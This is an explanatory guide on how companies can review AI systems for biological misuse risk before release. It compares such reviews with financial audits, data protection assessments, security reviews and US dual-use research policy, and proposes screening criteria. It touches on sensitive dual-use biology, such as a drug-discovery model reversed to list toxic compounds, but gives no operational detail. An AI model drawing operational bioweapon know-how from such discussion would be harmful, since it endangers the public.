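# How firms should assess biological misuse and safety risks of AI systems before deploying them

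## The basic ideas of biological risk from AI systems

A biological risk review is a structured assessment that a company makes before deploying an AI system, to determine whether the system could contribute to deliberate or accidental biological harm. That harm could range from one infected laboratory worker to a pandemic. The subject took shape around 2023, when chatbots had begun to answer specialist questions in biology and other AI models could already design working proteins. AI systems have since begun to plan experiments and control laboratory robots. These abilities help researchers develop vaccines and drugs, so leaving biology out of a product altogether would remove much of its value. A company therefore has to work out how much its system adds to the danger, depending on who uses it.

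### Safety, security and dual use

The older terms in this field, biosafety and biosecurity, come from laboratories. The World Health Organization (WHO) handbook for institutions that handle dangerous material, *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024), defines biosafety as the principles, technologies and practices that prevent unintentional exposure to biological agents or their inadvertent release. A hospital technician who puts on gloves and opens a patient's sample inside a ventilated cabinet is practising biosafety. Biosecurity aims to prevent unauthorised access to biological material and its theft, misuse or deliberate release. Locking the hospital's freezer and recording who took which vial are biosecurity measures. Many precautions, such as staff training and inventory control, serve both purposes, and WHO treats the two as a continuum.

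WHO's definition of biosecurity also covers information, methods and data, which is how the word came to apply to software. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) apply the terms to AI in much the same way, using biosecurity for deliberate or unauthorised harm and biosafety for accidents in legitimate research. Most assessments of AI so far have looked at deliberate harm. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, by the AI policy research institute GovAI, argues that accidents deserve more attention because AI is likely to draw more people into ambitious experiments.

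Knowledge and tools are dual-use when they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, as is common in biology. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity on the company's models, gave the standard example in a September 2026 report, The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, saying that the information behind a bioweapon "is also used to create an antidote or a vaccine". Chan and colleagues describe a starker case from chemistry, in which researchers took a drug-discovery model that normally steers away from toxic compounds and reversed its aim. Within hours, it had listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules. A list of forbidden topics is therefore inadequate for reviewers, because the same answer can help a vaccine laboratory or an attacker, depending on who receives it and what else they have.

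### The kinds of AI system

A general-purpose model is an AI model, usually a large language model, that performs many kinds of tasks, including biological ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a synthesis of the scientific evidence for policymakers, distinguishes the model from the system that a company builds around it. For example, ChatGPT is a system that combines a model such as GPT-5 with a chat interface, web access and content filters. The distinction matters because web access can increase what a user gets from the model, while filters can reduce it.

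A biological AI tool is a model trained mainly on biological data to predict or design things such as proteins or genomes. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. Evo 2 was trained on about nine trillion base pairs of DNA and generates sequences as long as a small genome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts both AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2 as general-purpose models, since users can adapt them to many tasks within biology. Companies planning a review will still find it more useful to classify models by training data, which is a good indication of who can use the product. A chatbot accepts questions in plain English. By contrast, in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (February 2026), a writer with a doctorate in neuroscience looked up a half-remembered protein in AlphaFold's database and could do little with the result.

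Agents are reducing that difference. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using software tools or equipment. One example is CRISPR-GPT, a set of cooperating language-model agents that plan gene-editing experiments and write the protocols. Junior researchers have used it to edit genes successfully. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer he expects that within a few years people will take their biology questions to agents, which will run the specialised tools and explain the results in ordinary language. It is not yet clear how much this helps someone without training, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little research on the question.

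### Two routes to greater harm

AI could make deliberate biological harm worse by giving more people the means to cause it, or by letting experts cause more severe harm than they could before. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) made this distinction early. It linked the first route to language models, which widen access to existing capabilities, and the second to biological design tools, which increase the maximum harm that skilled groups can cause. Together, the two types of system could enable many people to cause that greater harm.

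Chatbots could widen access to biological weapons because, unlike search engines, they combine scattered sources, fit explanations to the reader and can point out things the reader did not know to ask about. Sandbrink gives the example of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose biological weapons effort failed. One suggested reason is that its lead scientist, a trained virologist, misunderstood a basic fact about the material he was working with, which ChatGPT could readily explain by June 2023. Sandbrink grants that the cult also failed for other reasons, so correcting this misunderstanding might not have been enough.

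Evidence that AI could raise the ceiling of biological harm comes mostly from benign work. Researchers have used the Evo models to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and 16 of these viruses were viable in the laboratory. This is a real step beyond designing single proteins, but it is still some way from designing a weapon. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that researchers then confirmed by experiment. They add that novelty alone does not make a sequence dangerous. A high-consequence agent would probably need several further traits, such as the ability to spread between hosts.

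Sandbrink's pairing of system with route was always approximate, and it is less accurate now. He thought design tools might one day lower barriers too, if their designs worked without laboratory testing, and that language models might become strong designers themselves. Chan and colleagues now report that Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, has autonomously designed proteins that bind to chosen targets, and that experiments confirmed the designs. So a company with a chatbot cannot assume that only the access route applies to it.

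AI systems do not help all users equally. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Specialists mostly gain speed and breadth. State programmes are already capable, so they may get the least relative help, but even a modest improvement could matter more there because they have the staff and infrastructure to use it. Experts disagree about whether AI mainly helps people who already have expertise or enables people who have none.

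### Barriers outside the computer

Information is only part of what an attacker needs. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, an American think tank, calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on a long pathway. The attacker must still obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release the biological agent.

Materials are an obstacle because governments regulate many dangerous agents and some suppliers of synthetic DNA check their orders. Equipment costs money and may attract notice. Skill is harder to define because much of it is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people seldom write down. Sandbrink distinguishes manual skill, such as handling a pipette, from undocumented adjustments to a procedure that an expert could explain if asked. A good AI assistant might supply those adjustments, but it may be unable to teach the manual skill.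 Laboratory robots could in time reduce the need for that skill as well.

The risk also depends on motive. Transformer points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. The skill and the wish to cause mass harm seldom occur in the same person. This may be why attacks have been rare, so their rarity is less reassuring if AI supplies the skill to people who have the wish.

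When every stage must succeed, the hardest one limits the whole. If an attempt has *n* stages, and *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the chances of passing each one, given success in those before it, then

P(success) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ,

and the product can never exceed its smallest factor. Take two stages with invented numbers: planning succeeds half the time and laboratory work once in a hundred attempts. The attempt as a whole succeeds once in two hundred. Perfect help with planning would raise that to once in a hundred, and no further help with planning could raise it again. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies this reasoning to current models and identifies physical work and tacit knowledge as the binding constraints, so that large gains in information may barely change the real danger unless the later stages become easier too.

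Researchers dispute how firmly those constraints hold. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis arguing that other researchers overstate the tacit-knowledge barrier. The formula also describes a single attempt, while the risk to society comes from all attempts combined. Sandbrink notes that if AI merely makes the work look achievable, more groups may try, and one of them may succeed.

### Knowledge, capability, uplift and risk

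Public debate about AI and biology tends to confuse what a model knows, what it can do, how much it helps a person, and how likely harm is. A result about one of these is weaker evidence about the others than headlines suggest.

Knowledge is what a model can state correctly, and question-and-answer tests measure it. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which poses specialised laboratory troubleshooting problems, the leading model answered 43.8% of questions correctly, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own areas. The model's score is impressive, but it only measures how well the model answers questions.

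A system's capability is what it can accomplish, which depends on its tools as well as its model. Chan and colleagues describe one set of laboratory checks in which scripts from an OpenAI model directed a liquid-handling robot to assemble DNA with the expected sequences. A model without access to such equipment could contain all the relevant knowledge and still be unable to assemble DNA. Testing the model without tools can also miss what the finished product will be able to do with them.

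Uplift is how much better a person performs a task with the AI system than with the resources otherwise available, which are the baseline. If a web search would have produced the same correct answer just as easily, the model's answer adds no uplift, even if it looks alarming. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) separates help with knowledge, such as drafting a protocol, from help with carrying the protocol out at the bench. Published results differ between the two. In a 2026 study of computer-based tasks, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, whereas a randomised laboratory trial of 153 people found no significant improvement in completing the work with models from mid-2025. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such figures directly, because the studies measured different things.

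Risk combines the likelihood of an incident with the severity of its consequences. WHO distinguishes it from a hazard, which is anything that could cause harm and becomes a risk only once someone considers how likely and how severe that harm would be. A model with dangerous knowledge is a hazard. To assess the risk, a reviewer must also know who can use the model, what they intend, which materials they can obtain and which safeguards could stop them. A model that provides large uplift may pose little risk if its only users are vetted staff in a secure laboratory, while the risk may be considerable if millions of strangers, or one well-equipped group with bad intentions, gain even slight uplift.

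Of the four, risk is the one a company needs to know when deciding whether to release a system, but nobody can measure it directly. As Guerra told The Irish Times, "you can't test someone actually building a bioweapon". Researchers therefore use harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, and laws and treaties limit even some of those studies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that it is unclear whether current evaluations understate or overstate the risk. A company can still reach a reasoned judgement about the risk, but it should not present a test score as that judgement.

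### Who does these reviews now

A few frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have an established practice for assessing biological risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each test for biological capabilities under their own framework, which sets thresholds at which the company commits to further assessment or stronger safeguards. In 2025 all three added precautions to new models. OpenAI and Anthropic had no definitive evidence that their models had reached the relevant level of danger, but added the precautions because they could not rule it out.

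The practice has since become more elaborate. The Irish Times reported in September 2026 that the three companies vet users who want advanced capabilities, and that AI companies often use outside specialists such as SecureBio to help with testing. Anthropic's leading model, Fable, redirects most biology and chemistry requests to an older model that the company considers safer in those fields. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the same newspaper that scientists have not agreed on how much risk AI poses in biology.

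The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with frontier safety frameworks in November 2025, more than double the number at the start of that year. These frameworks describe tests and precautions that developers intend to carry out. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of the findings, *Second key update*, cautions that implementation can be mixed and that outsiders have difficulty verifying it. European law now requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess biological risks, but GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers keep wide discretion over method, which makes their results hard to compare.

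Outside this group, there is much less evidence that developers check for misuse before release. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a separate survey of 375 such tools, which found that only 3% had any safeguards. That figure measures safeguards rather than reviews, and many of the tools may not need safeguards. Still, it suggests that misuse checks before release are not routine in the field.

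## What financial, privacy and cybersecurity reviews offer as models

Most companies that have never checked a product for biological misuse already know other kinds of review. Auditors examine their accounts, privacy staff assess new uses of personal data, and security engineers attack their software before customers get it. In biology, university committees already review dangerous research. A company planning a biological review faces the same questions that the designers of these reviews had to settle: when to start, whom to put in charge, what standard to measure the product against, what to record, and who can withhold approval.

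### Financial audits

A statutory financial audit is a legally required examination of a company's accounts, usually carried out every year. An outside accounting firm checks the accounts against published accounting rules and issues an opinion on whether they present the company's finances fairly. The firm cannot check every transaction, so it decides which errors matter using a standard that accountants call materiality.

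In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies. Its standard on materiality, *AS 2105*, uses the Supreme Court's definition, under which a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. The auditor must turn that judgement into a specified amount of money before planning the work.

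Suppose an auditor decides that errors totalling $5 million would matter to a company's investors. The auditor then sets a lower limit for individual accounts, say $3 million, because small errors can add up and some will go undetected. Some items need an even lower limit. For example, a $200,000 payment to a director's relative could matter because of the conflict of interest. If new information changes what would matter to investors, the auditor has to reconsider all these figures.

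Developers could borrow the safety margin from financial auditing by setting their warning threshold somewhat below the level of AI ability that worries them, in case biological tests miss something. Auditing's requirement for a number is harder to borrow because most biological concerns are qualitative. Even the PCAOB accepts that auditors ordinarily cannot design procedures to find errors that matter only for qualitative reasons.

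An auditor also cannot stop a business from operating. If management refuses to correct a material error, the auditor can issue an adverse opinion and leave investors, lenders and regulators to react. That works fairly well for accounts, which mostly describe what has already happened, but a biological review has to judge a product before anyone uses it.

### Data protection impact assessments

Article 35 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires an organisation to assess a planned use of personal data before starting it if the use is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms.

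The organisation starts by screening the plan. Three kinds of use always need an assessment: extensive automated profiling that leads to legal or similarly significant decisions about people, large-scale use of sensitive data or criminal records, and large-scale monitoring of public places. National regulators must publish lists of other kinds of use that need one, and may publish lists of those that do not. This lets a hospital group that wants to analyse a million patient records quickly tell that it needs an assessment, and a bakery with a list of cake orders that it almost certainly does not.

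In the full assessment, the organisation must describe what it plans to do and why, consider whether the plan is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned, and set out its measures against those risks. If it has a data protection officer, it must ask for their advice, and where appropriate it should seek the views of the people whose data it will use. One assessment can cover a group of similar operations. If the risk later changes, the organisation must check that its practice still matches the assessment.

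If a high risk remains, the organisation must consult the regulator before it starts. Article 36 is awkwardly worded, because it refers to risk "in the absence of measures" to reduce it, which could describe nearly every plan that needed an assessment. The Greek data protection authority (HDPA) reads it more narrowly, as covering high risks that the organisation cannot adequately mitigate. If the regulator thinks the plan would break the law, it has up to eight weeks to give written advice, and can take six more weeks in complex cases. It can also ban the processing.

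This sequence suits biological risk. A quick screen excludes the many products with no bearing on biology, the company assesses the rest in detail, and an outside authority reviews only the hard cases. Referral depends on the risk that remains after safeguards, so a capable model with strong safeguards can avoid it even if the same model without them would not.

### Security reviews

Cybersecurity reviews are the closest model for assessing deliberate misuse, because software companies also face opponents who adapt. A review usually begins with threat modelling, in which the team identifies who might attack the product, what they would want and where it is exposed. Later, in a penetration test, authorised testers try to break into the product.

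Microsoft's *Phase 5*, a 2012 description of how the company prepared software for release, shows how such work can lead to a decision. Microsoft assigned a security advisor to each project and scheduled a Final Security Review four to six weeks before release. The review could not begin until the team had finished its earlier security checks. The advisor confirmed that the threat models were complete and that the team had dealt with every known threat. The advisor also re-examined problems the team had postponed and ruled on requests for exceptions.

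A project could pass, or pass with exceptions that the team had to log and fix in the next release. If the advisor and the team could not agree, the advisor could not approve the project and the team could not release it. The team could still appeal to higher management. It then wrote a report with the advisor on the risk and the reasons for the appeal, usually for the head of the business unit and the executive responsible for security and privacy.

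Microsoft's later guidance, *Establish security standards, metrics, and governance*, adds rules to keep standards from weakening over time. A company should decide in advance how severe a flaw must be before the team has to fix it, and never relax that threshold afterwards. Each exception needs a written reason, a plan for fixing the problem and an expiry date, and more severe risks need approval from more senior managers.

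Products also change after release. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's data security standard for businesses that handle card data, calls for an internal penetration test at least every 12 months and after any significant upgrade or change (WithPCI, *11.4.2 Internal penetration testing is performed*). The tester may be an employee but must be organisationally independent. The business must correct any weaknesses the test finds, then test again to confirm the correction (WithPCI, *11.4.4 Exploitable vulnerabilities and security weaknesses found during penetration testing are corrected*). For an AI system, a significant change could be a new version of the model, a looser filter or a connection to laboratory software.

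### Review of dual-use research

American universities have reviewed dual-use biological research under federal policies since the 2010s. On 20 July 2026 the government replaced those policies with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven listed ways and could seriously harm society. An agency may fund a project that only has the potential to do this after a review.

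The lead researcher first judges whether the project might fall under the policy and attests to that judgement in writing. If it might, the researcher prepares an initial analysis of risks and benefits with the university's institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people with expertise in the life sciences and no conflict of interest. If a funding agency is interested, the researcher and the committee write a full assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous. An independent federal body then makes a recommendation, ideally within 90 days, and the agency decides.

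After funding arrives, the committee checks the project at least once a year. If the work may have crossed into the banned category, the researcher must halt it immediately and notify the university and the funding agency within 24 hours. Universities and researchers that break the rules can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

In early October 2026 the government was still putting this system in place. Agencies had until 18 October to set up the independent body and until mid-November to issue guidance, while universities had until mid-January 2027 to form their committees. In the meantime, an earlier suspension of potentially dangerous federally funded work remained in force. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, had announced the policy in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) and was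 working on implementing it. NIH was also rewriting its rules on laboratory accidents. The draft in *Request for Comment* (2026), open for comment until 19 October, would extend those rules to all biohazards and strengthen universities' existing biosafety committees.

Most AI companies do not have to follow the policy, but they can draw ideas from it. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including building models and using them to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. It applies once someone proposes to make what the computer designed. Institutions without federal life-sciences funding need not comply, though the U.S. Government strongly encourages them to set up equivalent oversight.

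### The four reviews compared

| | Financial audit | Data protection impact assessment | Security review | Dual-use research review (US, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Legal duty, usually yearly | Likely high risk to people's rights and freedoms | Planned release; for card data, also every 12 months and after major changes | Proposal that may make a biological agent more dangerous |
| Who performs it | Outside accounting firm | The organisation, with advice from its data protection officer | Security specialists, with help from the product team | Lead researcher and university committee, then an independent federal body |
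| Standard | Accounting rules and materiality | Necessity, proportionality and risk to people | Security requirements and a severity bar fixed in advance | Seven listed outcomes and expert judgement of their likelihood |
| What it produces | Published opinion | Written assessment with planned safeguards | Approval, approval with exceptions, or an escalation report | Risk-benefit assessment, mitigation plan and recommendation |
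| Who can stop the project | Nobody directly; investors and regulators react | The regulator | The security advisor, unless senior management overrules | The funding agency, by refusing money; the researcher must halt work that becomes dangerous |

### The argument for a biological review

The argument by analogy with financial, privacy and cybersecurity reviews has four premises, which are not equally strong: biological misuse would harm people outside the company; product teams lack the expertise to recognise the danger; an early review costs less than withdrawing a product later; and a routine process stands up to launch pressure better than improvised judgement. If companies accept the existing reviews for these reasons, they also have reason to add a biological review for products that raise the risk of biological misuse.

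People outside an AI company would bear most of the harm from a biological attack. Economists call such a cost an externality, and it leaves the company with too little incentive to prevent the harm. In a hypothetical case, a release has a one in 100,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that costs the world $1 trillion, so the expected cost is $10 million. The company is worth $10 billion and can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $100,000. A $1 million review that halved the chance of disaster would save the world $5 million on average but save the company at most $50,000, so a company that counted only its own losses would skip the review.

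The premise that companies have too little incentive to prevent harm is weaker for accidents than for deliberate misuse. The person at risk from a faulty protocol is often the customer who asked for it, and companies have commercial reasons to keep customers safe. Where incentives are too weak, as with deliberate misuse, an internal review will not fully correct them, because the company's own staff conduct it and its own executives can overrule it. Investors want an outside auditor for much the same reason. The riskiest releases therefore need some outside involvement.

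Whether product teams lack expertise depends on the product. A team that builds protein-design software probably includes several people who can tell a routine biology question from a worrying one, while the engineers behind a general-purpose chatbot may include none. But people who know biology may still overlook misuse, as the scarcity of safeguards on biological AI tools suggests. American research policy has the lead researcher make the first judgement because they know the project, and adds a committee because they also want the grant. Companies that make biological tools need a second opinion for the same reason, even if they employ good biologists.

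The claim about cost is true only under certain conditions. A review pays for itself when

*c* < *p* × *L*,

where *c* is the cost of the review, including any delay, *p* is the chance that it finds a problem the company would otherwise have discovered after launch, and *L* is the extra cost of dealing with the problem at that point. A software company can estimate all three for ordinary security flaws from its own records. For biology, *p* is close to a guess. *L* depends on how the company distributes the system. If the model runs on the company's own servers, staff can tighten a filter or switch off a feature within hours, so correcting a mistake may look cheap. With an open-weight model, the company cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. Even on the company's own servers, a correction prevents only future misuse and cannot take back what a user has already learned.

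Early review also has an advantage that does not depend on the figures. Microsoft recommends setting security requirements during initial design because teams can then build them in with less disruption. If a company plans from the start to give verified researchers more access than the public, it can design its accounts and logs to support this, which would be much harder a week before launch.

Existing reviews only partly support the premise about launch pressure. In Microsoft's 2012 process, the team could not release a product until the advisor approved it or senior management overruled the objection. This put the burden on the people who wanted to go ahead and required a named executive to accept the risk. But those executives had their own launch dates to meet, so the pressure remained. Outside reviewers also feel pressure when the company pays them. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen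 gave the energy company Enron clean audit opinions in the years before Enron collapsed in 2001. A routine process makes it harder to ignore a warning quietly, but the company's leaders still have to be willing to delay a product.

Together, the premises justify some form of biological review for products that could plausibly raise the risk, but not a full review of every product. Reviews have drawbacks, which in biology can include weaker protection against disease. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infectious disease experts warn that the new American restrictions could weaken preparation for future outbreaks. An AI company that blocked large areas of virology to keep its review simple would run a similar risk.

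### Where the analogies fail

Financial auditors have detailed accounting rules, but biological reviewers have nothing comparable. Developers choose their own tests and thresholds, and until recently few outsiders could examine the full results. The testing organisation SecureBio reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and called its review "the first of its kind", according to a digest in Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*.

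This gap is serious, but other fields have managed with loose standards. The GDPR's test of "high risk" is imprecise, and European regulators adopted a common assessment template only in April 2026 (EDPB, *Enhancing compliance and consistency*, 2026), nearly eight years after the law took effect. The law firm Matheson's *EDPB adopts common DPIA template* describes a proposal to replace the separate national lists of uses that need an assessment with a single European list. American research policy applies a test of whether people with relevant expertise would expect a dangerous outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", and excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. A company could adopt that wording immediately, but two panels might apply it differently, so the company should record their reasoning as well as their verdicts.

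The shortage of loss data is a deeper problem. Security teams learn from frequent breaches, and auditors can study accounts that companies later had to correct. Biological attacks are so rare that a company cannot check whether its reviews predict them, and a record without incidents is weak evidence of safety. If every release carried the same independent chance *p* of a serious incident, the probability of seeing none in *n* releases would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large. A hundred releases without an incident would therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3% per release. A 3% chance of a pandemic with each release would be unacceptable. The real evidence is weaker still, because newer models are more capable than older ones and investigators may never learn that an attacker used AI.

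Testing can also create a hazard. When a penetration tester finds a hole in a website, the owner repairs it and the report loses most of its value to an attacker. Detailed evidence that a model can help with a biological weapon might stay useful to attackers for years, because a software update can't fix people's vulnerability to disease. Reviewers therefore have to limit what they ask the model to produce, who sees the results and what the company publishes. U.S. Government policy on research addresses the same problem. It lists an information hazard among the possible harms of a project, tells universities to protect sensitive material that committee members see, and requires the independent body to publish an annual report without details that could compromise security. This secrecy is justified, but it makes a poor review harder for outsiders to notice.

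The last difference is that a company may be unable to undo the harm. It can restate its accounts, patch its software and compensate people whose data it has leaked, but it cannot recall an infectious disease that is already spreading. Some software practices are therefore unsafe to copy. Microsoft allowed teams to release public test versions before completing the final security review, and to fix certain problems in the next release. If a system might seriously help an attacker, the company must complete the review before giving the public any access, and it should not be allowed to leave a severe risk unfixed until the next version. Microsoft's requirement that teams have someone on call around the clock is worth keeping, though it helps only if the company notices the misuse in time.

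Research oversight is closest to biological AI in subject, but a university committee examines one project by named people in a known laboratory, while an AI company is preparing to serve strangers whose projects do not yet exist. The company has to imagine its likely users, so its work is more like threat modelling than reviewing a grant application.

### Will the reviews become box-ticking?

Critics of corporate reviews argue that they become a formality. A product manager copies last year's answers, a reviewer with forty other forms approves them, and the launch goes ahead unchanged. For biological risk, this could be worse than having no review, because executives and customers would be reassured by a document that nobody had thought about. The lack of loss data adds to the danger, since a careless biological review could go unnoticed for decades, while a careless security review may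 lead to a breach within months.

The existing reviews have some defences against false declarations. Microsoft treated a false claim that a product was exempt from its security process as an immediate failure and reported it to executives. The new American policy lets the independent body audit up to 25% of the statements in which researchers say their work raises no concern. At the maximum rate, a researcher who made three false statements in a year would have about a 58% chance of facing at least one audit (1 − 0.75³), with up to five years of funding at stake. A company could similarly have an outside biologist re-examine a random sample of the products its initial screen cleared.

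Doing fewer full reviews would also help, because experts will read ten difficult cases more carefully than a thousand trivial ones. Microsoft gave its privacy advisors a formal role in products with a high privacy impact and required no additional review for products in the lowest category. NIH's draft biosafety policy likewise aims to remove red tape for low-risk research while strengthening the committees that examine the rest.

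None of this guarantees a careful review, and the American audits have no track record yet. Even a routine checklist has some value to a company that has never considered biology, since it may prompt someone to ask whether a new AI agent can order DNA. For a more experienced company, a better sign of careful review is whether its reviews ever change anything. If dozens of relevant products have passed review without a single delay, added safeguard or withdrawn feature, the critics are probably right about that company.

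## Which AI systems need a biological risk review

A company can reserve its experts' time for difficult cases by triaging its AI systems. Every system gets a short screening, and only the few that could plausibly add to biological harm get a full review. A product team should be able to finish the screening in under an hour using facts it already has, such as what data the model was trained on and what software it can operate. Whether the system could help an attacker should be left to the full review.

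Screening can flag systems that don't need a full review and miss some that do. Suppose a company has 500 AI systems, of which 10 need a full review, and its screening flags nine of those 10 along with 5% of the rest. Experts then review about 34 systems instead of 500, and about a quarter of those they review need it. One system that needed a review gets through. An outside biologist who re-examined a random tenth of the cleared systems would have only a one-in-ten chance of finding it, so spot checks mainly discourage careless answers. A needless review wastes some expert time, but a missed system could do far more harm. The screening questions should therefore be broad, and "don't know" should count as yes.

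### The possible triggers

General capability is the most obvious reason to review a chatbot, but it is hard to turn into a screening question. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, which collects leading developers' wording, quotes an Anthropic threshold for models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use biological weapons, and an OpenAI threshold for models that give novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. A product team can't tell whether a model meets either description without extensive testing. The team can more easily tell whether the model is more capable overall than any the company has already reviewed.

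Systems with no obvious link to biology can also need a biological risk review. Meta's Code World Model, for example, is an open-weight model for programming. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes tests of the model's biological and chemical knowledge and its ability to design and troubleshoot experiments. The report concludes that open release was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe.

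A firm that chooses which models to review by their general capability will miss small specialised ones, as will a firm that uses training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. An American executive order of 2023, since rescinded, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025), a white paper from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), shows that the lower limit sorted biological AI tools poorly. AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, exceeded the limit, with 1.38 × 10²³ operations. RFDiffusion, which designs new proteins and could therefore create greater hazards, took 2.14 × 10²⁰, less than a four-hundredth of the limit. A firm can use compute to flag large models for review, but it cannot rule out a biological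 risk because a model took little compute to train.

Asking whether a model was trained on sensitive biological data, such as data linking viral genomes to disease severity, identifies some of those small models. The question is less useful for general-purpose models, because their developers may not know everything in the training text. The answer also doesn't cover training after release. For example, Evo's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants, but Rivera notes that the model was trained further on such genomes soon after its release.

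If firms screened only for tools that can design biological sequences, they would flag RFDiffusion, along with many tools used for harmless purposes such as improving laundry enzymes. They would miss tools that only make predictions, some of which are among the most concerning because they can indicate how a change would affect a pathogen. The screening question should cover both design and prediction.

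Firms can easily check whether a system can control laboratory equipment or order DNA. Chan and colleagues rate ordinary data analysis as low risk but agents that carry out laboratory work as high risk, because the risk grows with autonomy even if no single output is sophisticated. Reviewing only systems with these abilities would leave out chatbots that advise a person who does the work by hand.

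Who uses a system and whether its weights are open affect how exposed it is, but these factors matter only if the system can do something relevant to biological risk. An open-weight model that forecasts rainfall does not need a biological review. Pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies already restrict access to many of their tools and data, and Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes open-source biological tools and data as the greater concern. Restricted systems still carry some risk, because vetted customers can have accidents and someone can steal their accounts.

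A question about open weights should also cover code and training data. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2026), Carter and Butchello point out that a competent user with enough computing power can rebuild an equivalent model from the code and data together. They sort tools into four risk levels and would allow full open release only at the lowest.

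A company can use the questions about capability, data and equipment to decide whether a system needs a full review, and the questions about users and weights to decide how demanding that review should be. It can skip the full review if an earlier one already covers the capability in question and the product adds nothing relevant.

### Proposals for drawing the line

Most public attention has gone to chatbots, but Halstead argues in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that biological AI tools may pose greater risks and probably need a different policy. Several researchers have tried to identify which of these tools deserve scrutiny.

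In an early proposal, published in *Science* in 2024, Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues called for governments to require evaluations of advanced biological models, concentrating on those trained with very large computing resources or on especially sensitive biological data. Using both criteria is better than using compute alone, but a small model trained on ordinary public protein structures, as RFDiffusion was, could meet neither.

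The Global Risk Index, by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, assesses individual tools instead (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). The researchers defined eight categories of tools, including protein engineering, the prediction of pathogen properties, and the planning and automation of experiments. They found 1,131 tools, slightly more than the 1,107 that Chan and colleagues cite, and chose 57 of the most advanced to assess. They rated each tool's misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability, and combined the results into one score.

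RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of the 57 tools as "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 as "Amber", meaning they needed case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 61.5% of the high-concern tools were fully open source, which works out at eight of the 13.

These proportions describe only the leading tools. The researchers did not score the other thousand or so, most of which are probably less worrying. The results will also go out of date quickly, since most of the 57 had appeared within the 18 months before the research.

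A company cannot look up its own product, because the index does not name the tools it assessed. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in the hackathon paper *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, think the names were left out deliberately to avoid guiding people who want to misuse the tools. They add that protein engineering had the most items requiring immediate action. A company can still apply the method to its own model, but should score each release option separately because availability affects the score. RAND is also planning a calculator that will let developers assess their own tools, though it will not certify that a tool is safe.

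Rivera's paper for the EBRC proposes that defined capabilities should trigger extra review. It gives two examples from the American National Academies: inferring from genetic data how readily a pathogen spreads or causes disease, and generating new viruses that can replicate. Private developers might have to report models with such capabilities and submit to government testing before deployment, while federally funded projects would need review before both funding and deployment.

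The paper sets no numerical thresholds. It recommends that the government define them with developers and biosecurity experts, and notes that current performance measures are difficult to translate into risk. The government has not followed the paper's advice on research oversight, since the July 2026 policy does not cover most purely computational work. Until thresholds are agreed, companies can use Rivera's examples as yes-or-no screening questions.

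### The dispute over ESM3

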